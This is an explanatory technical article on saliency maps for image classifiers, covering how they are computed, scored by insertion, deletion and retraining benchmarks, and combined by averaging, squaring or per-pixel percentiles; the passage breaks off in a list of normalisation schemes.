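# Ensembles of saliency maps and quantile optimisation of insertion curves

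## Saliency maps, how they are scored, and what can be combined

A saliency map, or attribution, scores each pixel of an image, or each feature of some other input, by how much it mattered to one prediction of a machine-learning model. People usually view it as a heatmap over the image. If a classifier labels a photograph "goldfish", the heatmap should be bright over whatever led to the label, which may be the fish or the water. People usually make saliency maps to check what a prediction is based on. *POLY-CAM* (Englebert, Cornu and De Vleeschouwer, 2022) gives the example of a network for detecting fractures in X-rays that appears to rely on the plaster cast rather than on any break in the bone.

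Dozens of methods compute saliency maps, and they often produce different maps for the same image and model. Retraining the model with another random seed can also change the map. An ensemble combines several maps (the base maps) into one (the aggregate) by averaging, voting or some other rule, with the aim of improving on any single map. Related work searches directly for the map that scores best on a particular test, the insertion curve. Whether either approach gives a better map depends on which of the field's several quality measures is used.

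### Where the maps come from

The simplest map is the gradient, $\partial S_c(x)/\partial x$, where $S_c(x)$ is the score that a model gives to class $c$ on image $x$. It measures the rate at which the score changes as each pixel changes slightly. One known weakness, described in *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017), is that a feature can have a strong effect overall but a small derivative at the image itself, because the score has levelled off there.

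Integrated Gradients deals with this by adding up gradients along a straight path from a reference image $x'$, often plain black, to the real image:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c(x' + \alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The scores then sum to the difference between the model's outputs on the image and on the reference. Grad-CAM computes the gradient only back to a late layer of the network, uses it to weight that layer's activation maps, and adds them up, so the result is limited to that layer's coarse resolution.

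Occlusion methods need no gradients. The basic version slides a blank square over the image and records how far the class score drops at each position. RISE, from Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, uses random masks instead. It hides random parts of the image thousands of times, and a pixel's score is the average class probability over the masks that left it visible:

$$S(\lambda) \approx \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}[M]\,N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(I \odot M_i)\, M_i(\lambda)$$

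Here $I$ is the image, $M_i$ is the $i$-th mask, $\odot$ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication and $\lambda$ is a pixel. Petsiuk and colleagues drew each mask on a 7 × 7 grid and enlarged it smoothly to full size. They used 4,000 masks for the classifier VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet50. LIME, a surrogate method, cuts the image into superpixels (patches of similar neighbouring pixels) and hides random selections of them. It then fits a linear model to the resulting outputs and uses the model's weights as the scores.

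Gradient maps tend to show scattered peaks, occlusion maps are smooth, and Grad-CAM-type maps are blocky. The maps also don't measure quite the same thing. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace the differences to choices inside each method, such as what it means for a feature to be absent, what the method compares the image with, and which perturbations count as nearby. Two maps of the same prediction can therefore disagree without either containing an error.

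### Insertion and deletion scores

There is normally no answer key for a saliency map, so the common tests change the image and watch the model. Petsiuk and colleagues introduced the two that matter most here. For the insertion score:

1. Sort the pixels from most to least important according to the map.
2. Start from a reference image with little or no content, such as a heavy blur.
3. Copy in the real pixels in that order, a batch at a time, and record the probability of the target class after each batch.
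4. Take the area under the resulting curve.

A good map should make the probability rise early, so higher is better. The deletion score runs the other way, replacing the most important pixels of the real image first, and lower is better. Let $x_{\text{ins}}(p)$ be the reference with the top fraction $p$ of pixels revealed, and $x_{\text{del}}(p)$ the real image with that same fraction removed. With $L$ equally spaced levels,

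$$\text{Insertion} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{k=1}^{L} f_c\big(x_{\text{ins}}(p_k)\big), \qquad \text{Deletion} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{k=1}^{L} f_c\big(x_{\text{del}}(p_k)\big)$$

where $f_c$ is the probability of class $c$. Suppose that with 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90% of the pixels revealed the model gives probabilities of 0.2, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9. They add up to 3.4, and dividing by five gives an insertion score of 0.68. (Each level sits in the middle of one fifth of the image, so this average is also an estimate of the area under the curve.) A worse map of the same image might give 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.9, for a score of 0.48. Both curves end in the same place, and the whole difference comes from how soon they rise. Real tests use finer steps: Englebert and colleagues moved 224 pixels at a time, 224 times, which covers a 224 × 224 image exactly.

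For a sense of scale, these are the scores that Petsiuk and colleagues reported for ResNet50 on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs:

| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Sliding-window occlusion | 0.662 | 0.142 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.677 | 0.123 |
| LIME | 0.694 | 0.122 |
| RISE | 0.727 | 0.108 |

The worst and best insertion scores differ by about 0.065, which gives a scale for judging later gains of 0.01 or 0.05. All four methods scored lower on VGG16, which Petsiuk and colleagues attribute to VGG16 being the weaker classifier. The insertion score therefore reflects the model as well as the map. In *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025) warn against comparing the raw curves of models whose probabilities are calibrated differently. They first rescale each curve by its own highest and lowest values.

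Both scores depend only on the order of the pixels. Step 1 sorts the map and later steps don't use its values, so a map with values of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 on three pixels gets the same result as one with 100, 2 and 1. A tiny change to the map usually leaves the order, and therefore the score, unchanged, and the score changes only in jumps. Optimising it by gradient descent so requires a smooth substitute, such as the one in *Learn to Rank* (2026).

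The other consequence is that an average of saliency maps depends on the scale of the base maps, even though each base map's insertion score does not. Suppose one map gives pixels A and B the scores 0.9 and 0.1, and a second map gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The average ranks A first, with 0.55 against 0.45. Multiplying the second map by ten can't change its insertion score, but the average becomes 1.45 for A and 4.05 for B, so B comes first. Anyone averaging maps from different methods therefore has to decide how to normalise them, and that decision can change the result.

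### Why the reference must be stated

The reference is whatever replaces the missing pixels, such as black, the mean colour, a blur or random noise. Petsiuk and colleagues chose a blur for insertion because sharp-edged regions on a plain canvas can themselves affect the classification. For example, a classifier may label an oval region on grey as a balloon. For deletion they used a constant value, since a good classifier can often infer the content of a small blurred patch from its surroundings. They also noted that starting from a blur raised the insertion scores of all methods. Insertion scores from a blurred start and a black start are therefore not directly comparable.

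*Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) points out that inserting the most important pixels first passes through the same images as deleting the least important first, provided that both tests use the same reference and change one pixel at a time. This equivalence no longer holds when one test uses a blur as its reference and the other uses black.

Which map is right can depend on the reference, as a two-pixel example shows. A linear model computes $3a + b$ on an image with $a = 0.5$ and $b = 1$, where 0 is black and 1 is white. Replacing the first pixel with black lowers the output by 1.5 and replacing the second lowers it by 1, so the best deletion order starts with the first. If the reference is mid-grey (0.5) instead, replacing the first pixel changes nothing, because it is already mid-grey, and replacing the second lowers the output by 0.5, so the best order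 starts with the second.

In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) proved a general version of this for linear models. With a black reference, the maps with the best deletion score are gradient-times-input, Integrated Gradients, RISE and occlusion. With uniform noise, they are the plain gradient and SmoothGrad. They then scored more than 15 methods on a ResNet50 with over 2,000 ImageNet images and found that the deletion ranking changed with the reference. The insertion ranking changed less, but they attribute this to images far from the model's training data.

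### Agreement, sensitivity and infidelity

Insertion and deletion score one map against a model. Other measures compare two maps with each other. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, built theirs from interviews with data scientists, and two of them recur. Top-$k$ overlap is the share of the $k$ highest-scoring features that two maps $A$ and $B$ have in common:

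$$\text{overlap}_k(A,B) = \frac{|\text{top}_k(A) \cap \text{top}_k(B)|}{k}$$

Spearman's rank correlation compares the complete orderings of the two maps. If there are $n$ features with no ties, and $d_i$ is the difference between the ranks that the two maps give feature $i$, the correlation is $1 - 6\sum d_i^2 / (n(n^2-1))$. It ranges from 1 for identical orders to −1 for opposite ones. If one map ranks five regions 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and another ranks them 2, 1, 3, 5, 4, the rank correlation is 0.8. The top-$k$ overlap for the same maps is 1 when $k = 2$ but 0 when $k = 1$, so it can depend strongly on $k$.

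Two random orderings of $n$ features have an average top-$k$ overlap of $k/n$, so even random maps can overlap heavily when $k$ is close to $n$. One of the datasets that Krishna and colleagues used has only seven features, and they took $k = 5$. Random maps would score 0.71 there on average, and no pair could score below 0.6. On images, top-$k$ overlap can understate agreement, because two maps can both highlight a dog's eye but share few exact pixels. Krishna and colleagues consider top-$k$ measures meaningful for superpixels but not for single pixels. They found a rank correlation of 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP (a related method) over superpixels, and of 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad over pixels. The two comparisons use different methods as well as different units, so the contrast can't be attributed to the units alone.

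Average sensitivity measures how much a map moves when the input moves slightly. In the compact form that Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions*, use, it is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\big[\,\|\phi(x) - \phi(x+\varepsilon)\|\,\big]$$

where $\phi(x)$ is the map for input $x$ and $\varepsilon$ is small random noise. Lower is better. Max-sensitivity takes the worst case in place of the average. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, add a sensible condition, which is to compare only neighbouring inputs with the same model output. Without it, a map that moved because the prediction moved would count as unstable. Halving every score in a map also halves its sensitivity, so comparisons need maps on a common scale.

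Infidelity is a test against the model, like insertion, but it uses the values in the map as well as their order. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define it as

$$\mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[\big(I^{\top}\phi(x) - (f(x) - f(x-I))\big)^2\Big]$$

where $I$ is now a random perturbation, large enough to matter. The first term is the change in output that the map predicts and the second is the change that actually happens. If a map predicts a drop of 0.3 and the model's output drops by 0.5, that perturbation contributes 0.04. Lower is better.

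Infidelity and insertion can easily rank maps differently. For example, a model computes $2a + b$ from two pixels at $a = b = 1$, and each perturbation blacks out one pixel, with equal chance for either. A map with scores (20, 10) has the right order and so the best possible insertion score, but its infidelity is 202.5. A map with scores (1.4, 1.6) has the wrong order but an infidelity of only 0.36. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) proved in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that infidelity and two other common tests can each favour opposite explanations of the same output. The other two tests measure how well the prediction survives when only the top features remain, and how far it falls when they are removed. Each is a single point on an insertion or deletion curve.

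### Four things to combine

The most obvious maps to combine are those that different methods, such as Grad-CAM, LIME and RISE, produce for the same prediction by the same model. Scale matters most in this case because the raw values have different units.

A second option is to keep one method and feed it noisy copies of the input. SmoothGrad averages the maps of $n$ copies, each with fresh Gaussian noise:

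$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} M_c(x + \varepsilon_k), \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

Smilkov and colleagues proposed SmoothGrad because gradients fluctuate sharply over changes to the image too small to see. They found that the partial derivatives at a single pixel changed significantly along a short line between two images that look identical to a person. Judging by eye, they found that noise of 10 to 20% of the pixel range gave the clearest maps, and that using more than 50 noisy copies made little further difference. Decker and colleagues later measured stability on VGG16, where SmoothGrad cut the average sensitivity of the gradient map from 0.994 to 0.784.

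VarGrad uses the same noisy copies as SmoothGrad but takes the variance of the gradients at each pixel instead of the mean. In a linear model the gradient is the same for every copy, so SmoothGrad returns the model's weights and VarGrad returns zero everywhere. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) cites a similar analysis, in which VarGrad is independent of the gradient and reflects higher-order derivatives.

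But VarGrad did better in a test by Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They replaced the pixels that each method ranked highest with the mean colour, in both training and test images, and trained five new ResNet-50 networks on the altered images for each setting. Accuracy should fall if the missing pixels carried information. Whether combining several maps helped depended on the rule used to combine them. Plain SmoothGrad did worse than a single map, while VarGrad and a version of SmoothGrad that squares the maps before averaging did far better than single maps or random guessing.

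The third option is to combine maps from retrained models, which share a training recipe and differ only in random seed or in small changes to the data. Retrained models are different functions, whereas noisy copies of an input all go through the same network. The maps from retrained models may therefore differ because the models actually rely on different pixels.

Fourth, maps made with masks of different sizes can be combined, which avoids relying on a single size. An occlusion map depends on how large the hidden patches are, and Petsiuk and colleagues found that RISE can give noisy maps when objects vary in size. Smaller patches give finer detail but need more samples. For this reason, the maps had more speckles when Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020) moved from a 16 × 16 grid to a 30 × 30 one in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*.

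### Two meanings of "quantile"

One meaning of "quantile" is a per-pixel percentile. At each pixel, an aggregate can take the median, or any other percentile, of the base maps' values. If five maps give a pixel the values 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, the median, or 50th percentile, is 0.2 and the mean is 0.34.

The other meaning is a replacement level, the fraction of pixels that an insertion or deletion test has swapped at one point on its curve. This is the "quantile" in Ensemble Quantile Optimization, which works on the insertion curve. The two meanings are easy to confuse because a replacement level of 30% selects the pixels that score above the 70th percentile. But that percentile is taken over all the pixels in one map, whereas a per-pixel percentile is taken over several maps' scores at one pixel.

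### Stability, faithfulness and truth about the data

A map is stable if it changes little when the input, the seed or the training run changes. Stability alone is easy to get. Yeh and colleagues observe that a map that is the same for every input has a perfect sensitivity score of zero but no content. Stability doesn't always conflict with the other aims, though, and they showed that moderate smoothing can lower both sensitivity and infidelity.

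A saliency map is faithful if it matches what a particular model's output depends on. A faithful map can still look noisy. Smilkov and colleagues allowed that the speckle in gradient maps might be accurate because the network uses scattered pixels, in which case smoothing would remove accurate information about the network.

A map can be faithful to the network without being true of the data. In the X-ray example, a faithful map highlights the plaster cast, while a map that highlighted the fracture would be medically correct but would misdescribe the network. Sarpong and Commey note that most attributions describe associations relative to a chosen reference, and become causal only under assumptions that authors rarely state. Even in ordinary photographs, the evidence a network uses can differ widely from the evidence available. Hooker and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 retrained on ImageNet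 with a random 90% of the pixels blanked out still reached 63.5% accuracy, against 76.7% on full images. The data evidently contain many overlapping sets of sufficient evidence, and a given network needs only some of them. An average of maps over many retrained networks may therefore summarise the evidence in the data fairly without describing any one of those networks.

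## Averaging the maps of several methods

The simplest way to combine several methods' maps of one prediction is to average them pixel by pixel. Rieger and Hansen first posted a version of this in 2019 and describe it in *A simple defense against adversarial attacks on heatmap explanations* (2020). They took the idea from ensembles of predictive models, where averaging several imperfect models often gives smaller errors than using one alone. It is less clear that averaging improves saliency maps in the same way, because they normally have no right answer to be checked against, unlike predictions.

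### AGG-Mean and AGG-Var

Their first aggregate, AGG-Mean, rescales each base map so that its scores sum to one and then takes the mean. With $J$ base maps, where $E_{j,i}$ is the rescaled score of pixel $i$ in map $j$, the aggregate is

$$\bar{E}_i = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} E_{j,i}$$

The rescaling puts the maps on the same scale, and Rieger and Hansen say it reflects an assumption that all the methods are equally good. But equal totals don't give the maps equal influence. Suppose one map spreads its weight evenly over 100 pixels of a 224 × 224 image and another spreads it evenly over the whole image. The first gives each of its 100 pixels 0.01, and the second gives every pixel about 0.00002. The first map then almost entirely determines which pixels rank highest in the average. Maps with negative scores are also a problem, because their positive and negative values can sum to nearly zero.

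AGG-Var, the second aggregate, lowers the score of pixels on which the methods disagree:

$$E^{\text{Var}}_i = \frac{\bar{E}_i}{\sigma_i + c}$$

$\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of the $J$ scores at pixel $i$. The constant $c$ keeps the result from becoming very large where the methods agree almost perfectly. Rieger and Hansen set it to ten times the mean standard deviation, after trying multiples of 1, 10 and 100. This large constant makes the penalty for disagreement mild. If a pixel's standard deviation is three times the mean, its denominator is 13 times the mean, against 10 for a pixel with no disagreement, so it loses 23% of its score. AGG-Var will therefore often order the pixels much as AGG-Mean does.

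### What averaging guarantees

The theoretical case for AGG-Mean rests on a short piece of algebra. Assume that a true map $T$ exists, and measure the error of a map by its squared distance from $T$. The error of base map $j$ can be split by going through the average:

$$\|E_j - T\|^2 = \|\bar{E} - T\|^2 + \|E_j - \bar{E}\|^2 + 2\,(E_j - \bar{E})^{\top}(\bar{E} - T)$$

Now average both sides over the $J$ maps. The deviations $E_j - \bar{E}$ sum to zero by the definition of a mean, so the last term disappears:

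$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j}\|E_j - T\|^2}_{\text{mean error of the members}} = \underbrace{\|\bar{E} - T\|^2}_{\text{error of the average}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j}\|E_j - \bar{E}\|^2}_{\text{spread of the members}}$$

The spread can't be negative, so the average's error is never larger than the mean error of the individual maps, and it is strictly smaller unless all the maps are identical. Rieger and Hansen sum the same expression over many images and call the spread "epistemic uncertainty", meaning uncertainty from not knowing which map is right.

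A two-pixel example shows how much this leaves undecided. Suppose the true map is (1, 0), so only the first pixel matters, and two methods give (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9).

| Map | Scores | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| First method | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.02 |
| Second method | (0.1, 0.9) | 1.62 |
| Mean error of the two | | 0.82 |
| Average of the two maps | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.50 |

The spread is 0.32, and 0.50 + 0.32 = 0.82, which matches the formula. The average has a lower error than the typical member, but its error is still 25 times that of the first method. It also ties the two pixels, although each method scored one clearly above the other. A reader who sees only the aggregate would conclude that the evidence is evenly split. AGG-Var doesn't help, because the two pixels have the same mean and standard deviation.

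The spread term does not depend on the true map. If the truth were (0, 1) instead, the second method would be the more accurate one, and the table would have the same numbers with the two methods swapped. The guaranteed gain over the typical member would still be 0.32, because it depends only on how far apart the maps are. This gain is therefore largest when the methods conflict most, which is also when a reader has most reason to look at them separately. When the methods agree, the guaranteed gain is zero. If both give (0.4, 0.6), the average is also (0.4, 0.6) and has the same error.

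The average can be more accurate than the best individual map if the maps' errors are in opposite directions. For example, if the true map is (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and the two base maps are (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0.6, 0, 0.4), each base map has an error of 0.08 and their average is exactly right. In general, the average of two maps is more accurate than the better one when their errors differ by less than half the squared distance between the maps. In the first example, the errors differ by 1.60 and half the squared distance is 0.64, so the average is less accurate than the better map. Applying this condition requires knowing the true map.

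The guarantee also concerns the values in the map, while insertion and deletion scores depend on their order. Suppose the truth is (1, 0) again and three methods give (0.51, 0.49), (0.51, 0.49) and (0.1, 0.9). Two of the three have the right order, but their average, about (0.37, 0.63), reverses it. The average still has a squared error of 0.79, below the methods' mean of 0.86. So an aggregate can satisfy the theorem and still get a worse insertion score than most of its members.

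It is doubtful that a single true map exists. As the linear examples in the previous section showed, the best map can change with the reference, so two methods that use different references may produce maps that are each correct for a different question. The spread between the maps then reflects differences in definition as well as error, and their average is a compromise between the answers to two questions.

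### The segment-removal test

The algebra can't establish that an average beats the best single method, so the question needs experiments and a score to judge them by. Rieger and Hansen proposed one in *IROF* (Rieger and Hansen, 2020), short for "iterative removal of features". It is close to a deletion score, but it removes whole segments instead of pixels:

1. Cut the image into superpixels, here called segments.
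2. Rank the segments by the mean score that the map gives to their pixels.
3. Replace the segments with the dataset's mean colour, starting from the top, and record the class score after each one.
4. Divide the curve by the class score of the intact image, and take the area *over* it.

Averaged over $N$ images, with $x_n^{(l)}$ for image $n$ after the removal of $l$ segments, the score is

$$\text{IROF} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \text{AOC}\left(\frac{f_c(x_n^{(l)})}{f_c(x_n^{(0)})}\right)_{l=0}^{L}$$

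where AOC is the area over the curve. Higher is better, since a good ranking makes the class score collapse early. The reason for using segments is that neighbouring pixels carry nearly the same information, so removing one of them changes little. Dividing by the original score makes images with different starting confidence comparable.

Rieger and Hansen applied the test to single methods on five networks trained on ImageNet, where Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad did better than the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients. SmoothGrad averages maps over noisy copies of the input rather than over methods, so its lead over the plain gradient is some evidence that averaging can help. On a network trained to classify skin lesions, SmoothGrad scored 35.3 and the plain gradient scored 25.7. But Grad-CAM scored 35.2 there with a single map, so a similar gain was possible without averaging.

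How reliable these numbers are depends on the test, which Rieger and Hansen checked by comparing gradient maps with a random ranking on forty images. The test clearly distinguished the two when the replacement colour was the mean colour ($p \approx 0.000004$), but not when it was black ($p = 0.12$).

They also scored an edge detector, the Sobel filter, which uses the image but not the network. On ImageNet it did worse than all the gradient-based methods they tried. On the skin-lesion network it scored 30.3, better than the gradient map and Integrated Gradients (29.2). A random order scored 19.2. So a map can score fairly well on this test by following the outlines of objects, and an average of several maps may get part of its score this way too.

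In practice, an average of different methods can also be worse than the best of them, as Xu, Anguita and colleagues (2026) found when they averaged ten methods on ImageNet in *Ensembling Post-Hoc Image Explanations*. One likely reason is the choice of methods, since a plain average gives a poor method as much weight as a good one. Decker and colleagues optimise the weights to address this.

The effect of the choice of members is visible in a test that Rieger and Hansen ran against human judgement. They used ninety images on which ten people had marked the parts that they found important, and measured the cosine similarity between those marks and each map. (The measure is 1 when two maps are proportional to each other.)

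| Map | VGG19 | ResNet50 | ResNet101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| AGG-Mean | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| AGG-Var | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Mean of SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.69 |

Averaging only the two best methods gave the highest similarity on both ResNets. Rieger and Hansen picked those two because they had done best on these same images, so the comparison is somewhat biased in the pair's favour. They write that the aggregates matched the best single methods without surpassing them. AGG-Var scored higher than every single method on all three networks, but Rieger and Hansen give the standard errors only as below 0.05, so gaps of 0.03 may be noise. Agreement with people is also a different property from faithfulness, as the X-ray example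 showed.

### Manipulated inputs

The clearest gain from averaging is in robustness. Someone who wants to hide what a model relies on can make an image's saliency map show something harmless by altering the image too slightly to change its appearance or label. Rieger and Hansen used 100 images and the VGG16 network to test whether an average resists this better than the individual maps. They averaged three maps: the plain gradient; guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative signals on the way back through the network; and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back layer by layer. They included Integrated Gradients for comparison but left it out of the average because it was too slow.

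The table shows how much more each map resembled the attacker's target after the manipulation than before, where zero means no effect. The attacker knew which methods went into the average.

| Map | Rise in correlation with the target | Rise in overlap of the top 10% of pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.74 | 0.40 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| LRP | 0.81 | 0.49 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.82 | 0.47 |
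| AGG-Mean | 0.54 | 0.24 |

Averaging made the manipulation less effective, but the correlation still rose by 0.54, which is a large change. By mean squared error, the average was hardly better than the gradient map, though Rieger and Hansen found that this measure matched visible changes poorly. In a further test, the manipulation was meant to remove all relevance from the central quarter of the map. The average kept only 14% of the relevance originally there, compared with between 1 and 6% for the single methods.

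They suspect that averaging different methods smooths the map's response to small changes in the image, much as SmoothGrad does, but with less computation. They also found that a manipulation aimed at guided backpropagation carried over poorly to LRP. This helps the average, because the LRP map dilutes the manipulated one. But averaging also hides the disagreement between the two maps, which could warn a reader who compares them side by side that something is wrong with the input.

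### Averaging against squaring

ROAR ("remove and retrain"), the benchmark of Hooker and colleagues, gives a much less favourable picture of averaging. They combined 15 noisy copies of one method's map instead of maps from different methods, but the arithmetic is the same. ROAR retrains the network on images with missing pixels, since it may otherwise fail on them just because it has never seen such images. When a random 90% of pixels were removed, an ImageNet network that had not been retrained fell to 0.5% accuracy, while the retrained one reached the 63.5% mentioned earlier. Nearly all of the drop without retraining therefore came from the images being unfamiliar.

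They checked the logic on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information. They used the worst possible ranking, with the four useful features last. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, which made the ranking look good, but with retraining it stayed level until 75% of the features had been removed and the useful ones began to disappear. Retraining takes a lot of computing. Rieger and Hansen estimated that running the benchmark on the methods they considered would take 241 days on eight graphics processors, so they left it out. The benchmark also tests the maps on new networks, which may not use the same pixels as the network that the maps describe.

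The table gives accuracy on Birdsnap, a set of bird photographs, after removing the 90% of pixels that each map ranked highest. Lower accuracy means a better map. Accuracy was 66.7% on intact images and 38.1% when pixels were removed at random.

| Base method | Single map | SmoothGrad | SmoothGrad-Squared | VarGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 56.1 | 65.0 | 12.4 | 9.2 |
| Integrated Gradients | 60.3 | 64.5 | 14.9 | 16.4 |
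| Guided backpropagation | 59.8 | 47.7 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

SmoothGrad made the gradient and Integrated Gradients maps worse. It improved guided backpropagation, but not enough to beat random removal. The pattern was the same on Food-101, a set of photographs of dishes, where SmoothGrad raised the gradient's figure from 78.4 to 83.1 and SmoothGrad-Squared lowered it to 8.3. The figure for random removal was 68.4.

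The three rules differ only in what they do with the same 15 numbers at each pixel. Write $g_k$ for the score on noisy copy $k$ and $\bar{g}$ for the mean of the $n$ scores. SmoothGrad takes $\bar{g}$. SmoothGrad-Squared takes the mean of the squares, which splits into two parts:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} g_k^2 = \bar{g}^{\,2} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}(g_k - \bar{g})^2$$

The second part is VarGrad. Setting the true map to zero in Rieger and Hansen's decomposition gives the same identity. SmoothGrad uses only the mean, VarGrad uses only the spread, and SmoothGrad-Squared uses both.

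Suppose that one pixel has gradients of 3, −3, 3 and −3 on four noisy copies, and another has 1 on all four. The first pixel clearly affects the output more, but SmoothGrad ranks it lower because its mean is 0 and the other's is 1. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad rank it higher, because its mean square and variance are both 9, against 1 and 0 for the other pixel. Hooker and colleagues found that on many images the mean gradient was much smaller than the mean squared gradient. The squared mean is then negligible, so SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad nearly coincide. On ImageNet, with 90% of pixels removed, accuracy was 11.1% for SmoothGrad-Squared and 10.4% for VarGrad.

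Squaring also removes the sign. SmoothGrad ranks pixels with strongly negative scores at the bottom, even though the output is sensitive to them. But removing the sign explains only part of the gain. Squaring a single map ranks its pixels by absolute value, which raised the single methods only slightly above random. The large improvement came from squaring the noisy maps before averaging them.

VarGrad treats a pixel as more important when its saliency varies more under input noise, whereas AGG-Var lowers a pixel's score when different methods disagree about it. These approaches are compatible because the variation has different sources, but neither result supports a general rule for handling disagreement between maps.

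### What the retraining benchmark rewards

Hooker and colleagues also ran the reverse test, keeping only the highest-ranked pixels and retraining. Higher accuracy here indicates a better map, and the methods rank in a different order. With 10% of the pixels kept on Birdsnap, SmoothGrad on gradients reached 64.6%, SmoothGrad-Squared 55.3%, VarGrad 55.0% and a random choice 37.2%. The researchers set this test aside because it separated the methods poorly. That is true when most of the pixels remain, but with only 10% kept, the accuracies ranged from 37% to 65%.

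Oddly, SmoothGrad gave almost the same accuracy with only the top 10% of its ranking (64.6%) as with only the bottom 10% (65.0%), which is what remains after the top 90% is removed. One plausible reason is that the ranking is signed, so the bottom holds the strongly negative gradients. Another is that the retrained network doesn't need the pixels at all.

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found strong evidence for the second reason. Suppose the task is to decide whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good map leads to the removal of the object, but this leaves a hole on the same side, and a retrained network can infer the answer from the hole. Its accuracy stays high, so the good map gets a bad score. To measure the effect, they trained a network on only the shapes of the removed regions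 in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. When SmoothGrad applied to Integrated Gradients determined the regions, this network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network that saw the full images.

Rong and colleagues then made the removed pixels harder to detect by filling each one with a weighted average of its eight neighbours plus a little noise, instead of a fixed colour. With the fixed colour, SmoothGrad on Integrated Gradients had been the worst of four variants when the most important pixels were removed first and the best when the least important were removed first. With the new filling it was the best in both orders, followed by the single map, the squared version and VarGrad. Over eight methods, the rank correlation between the two removal orders rose from −0.01 to 0.61. The new filling thus reversed the ranking that Hooker and colleagues had found for Integrated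 Gradients, though the squared version of guided backpropagation still did well. It also made retraining almost unnecessary, because the rankings with and without retraining now had correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 in the two removal orders. Rong and colleagues call the version without retraining ROAD, and it took about 1% of the computing time of the version with retraining.

A separate problem is that both benchmarks favour smooth maps. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023, revised for a 2026 workshop) describes a test that removed 90% of each image in a set of bird photographs without using any model. The retrained network still reached 62% accuracy when the removed pixels were scattered at random, but only 5.3% when they formed one random rectangle of the same area. The rectangle contains no information about what a network uses, yet its score is about as good as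 the best that Hooker and colleagues found on their own set of birds. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad tended to remove whole objects, so some of the two methods' success probably comes from the shape of what they remove.

Song and colleagues then blurred existing maps. Blurring uses only the map, so it can't add information about the model. It still improved the mean score in 76 of 81 comparisons under retraining, and in 78 of 81 under ROAD. They also built an example where the score improves while all the information about the model disappears. The label is a copy of the first of two pixels, and the original map points to whichever pixel the model uses. A processed map that always points to the first pixel scores better, because removing that pixel always removes the information about the label, but this map is the same for every model.

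This bias also matters for averages, because averaging several maps usually smooths them. The aggregate could therefore score higher because of the smoothing alone. Blurring the best single map by a similar amount would be an easy way to check this. Rieger and Hansen's segment test is probably less affected, because it removes the same segments for every map and uses the map only to order them.

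## Percentiles and confidence bounds at each pixel

When saliency maps are averaged, a high score from one method can offset a low score from another. Percentiles and confidence bounds handle such disagreements differently. *Fidelity of Ensemble Aggregation for Saliency Map Explanations using Bayesian Optimization Techniques* (Mahlau and Nolde, 2022) compares both with the mean. Mahlau and Nolde combined the maps that seven methods produced for a ResNet18, using 2,000 ImageNet images and 2,000 traffic-sign photographs. They wanted an aggregate more faithful to the model than any of the individual maps, and they measured faithfulness by insertion and deletion scores.

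### Putting the maps on one scale

A rule that compares seven scores at one pixel needs them on a common scale, so Mahlau and Nolde also compared several normalisations. Researchers in this area mostly use one of the following:

- Min-max scaling sends a map's lowest value to 0 and its highest to 1. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, describes it as widely used. The benchmark *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) takes absolute values first, which removes the difference between evidence for a class and evidence against it.
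- Standardisation subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation.
- Robust standardisation subtracts the median and divides by the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles.
- Second-moment scaling divides by the standard deviation without subtracting anything, so positive scores stay positive.
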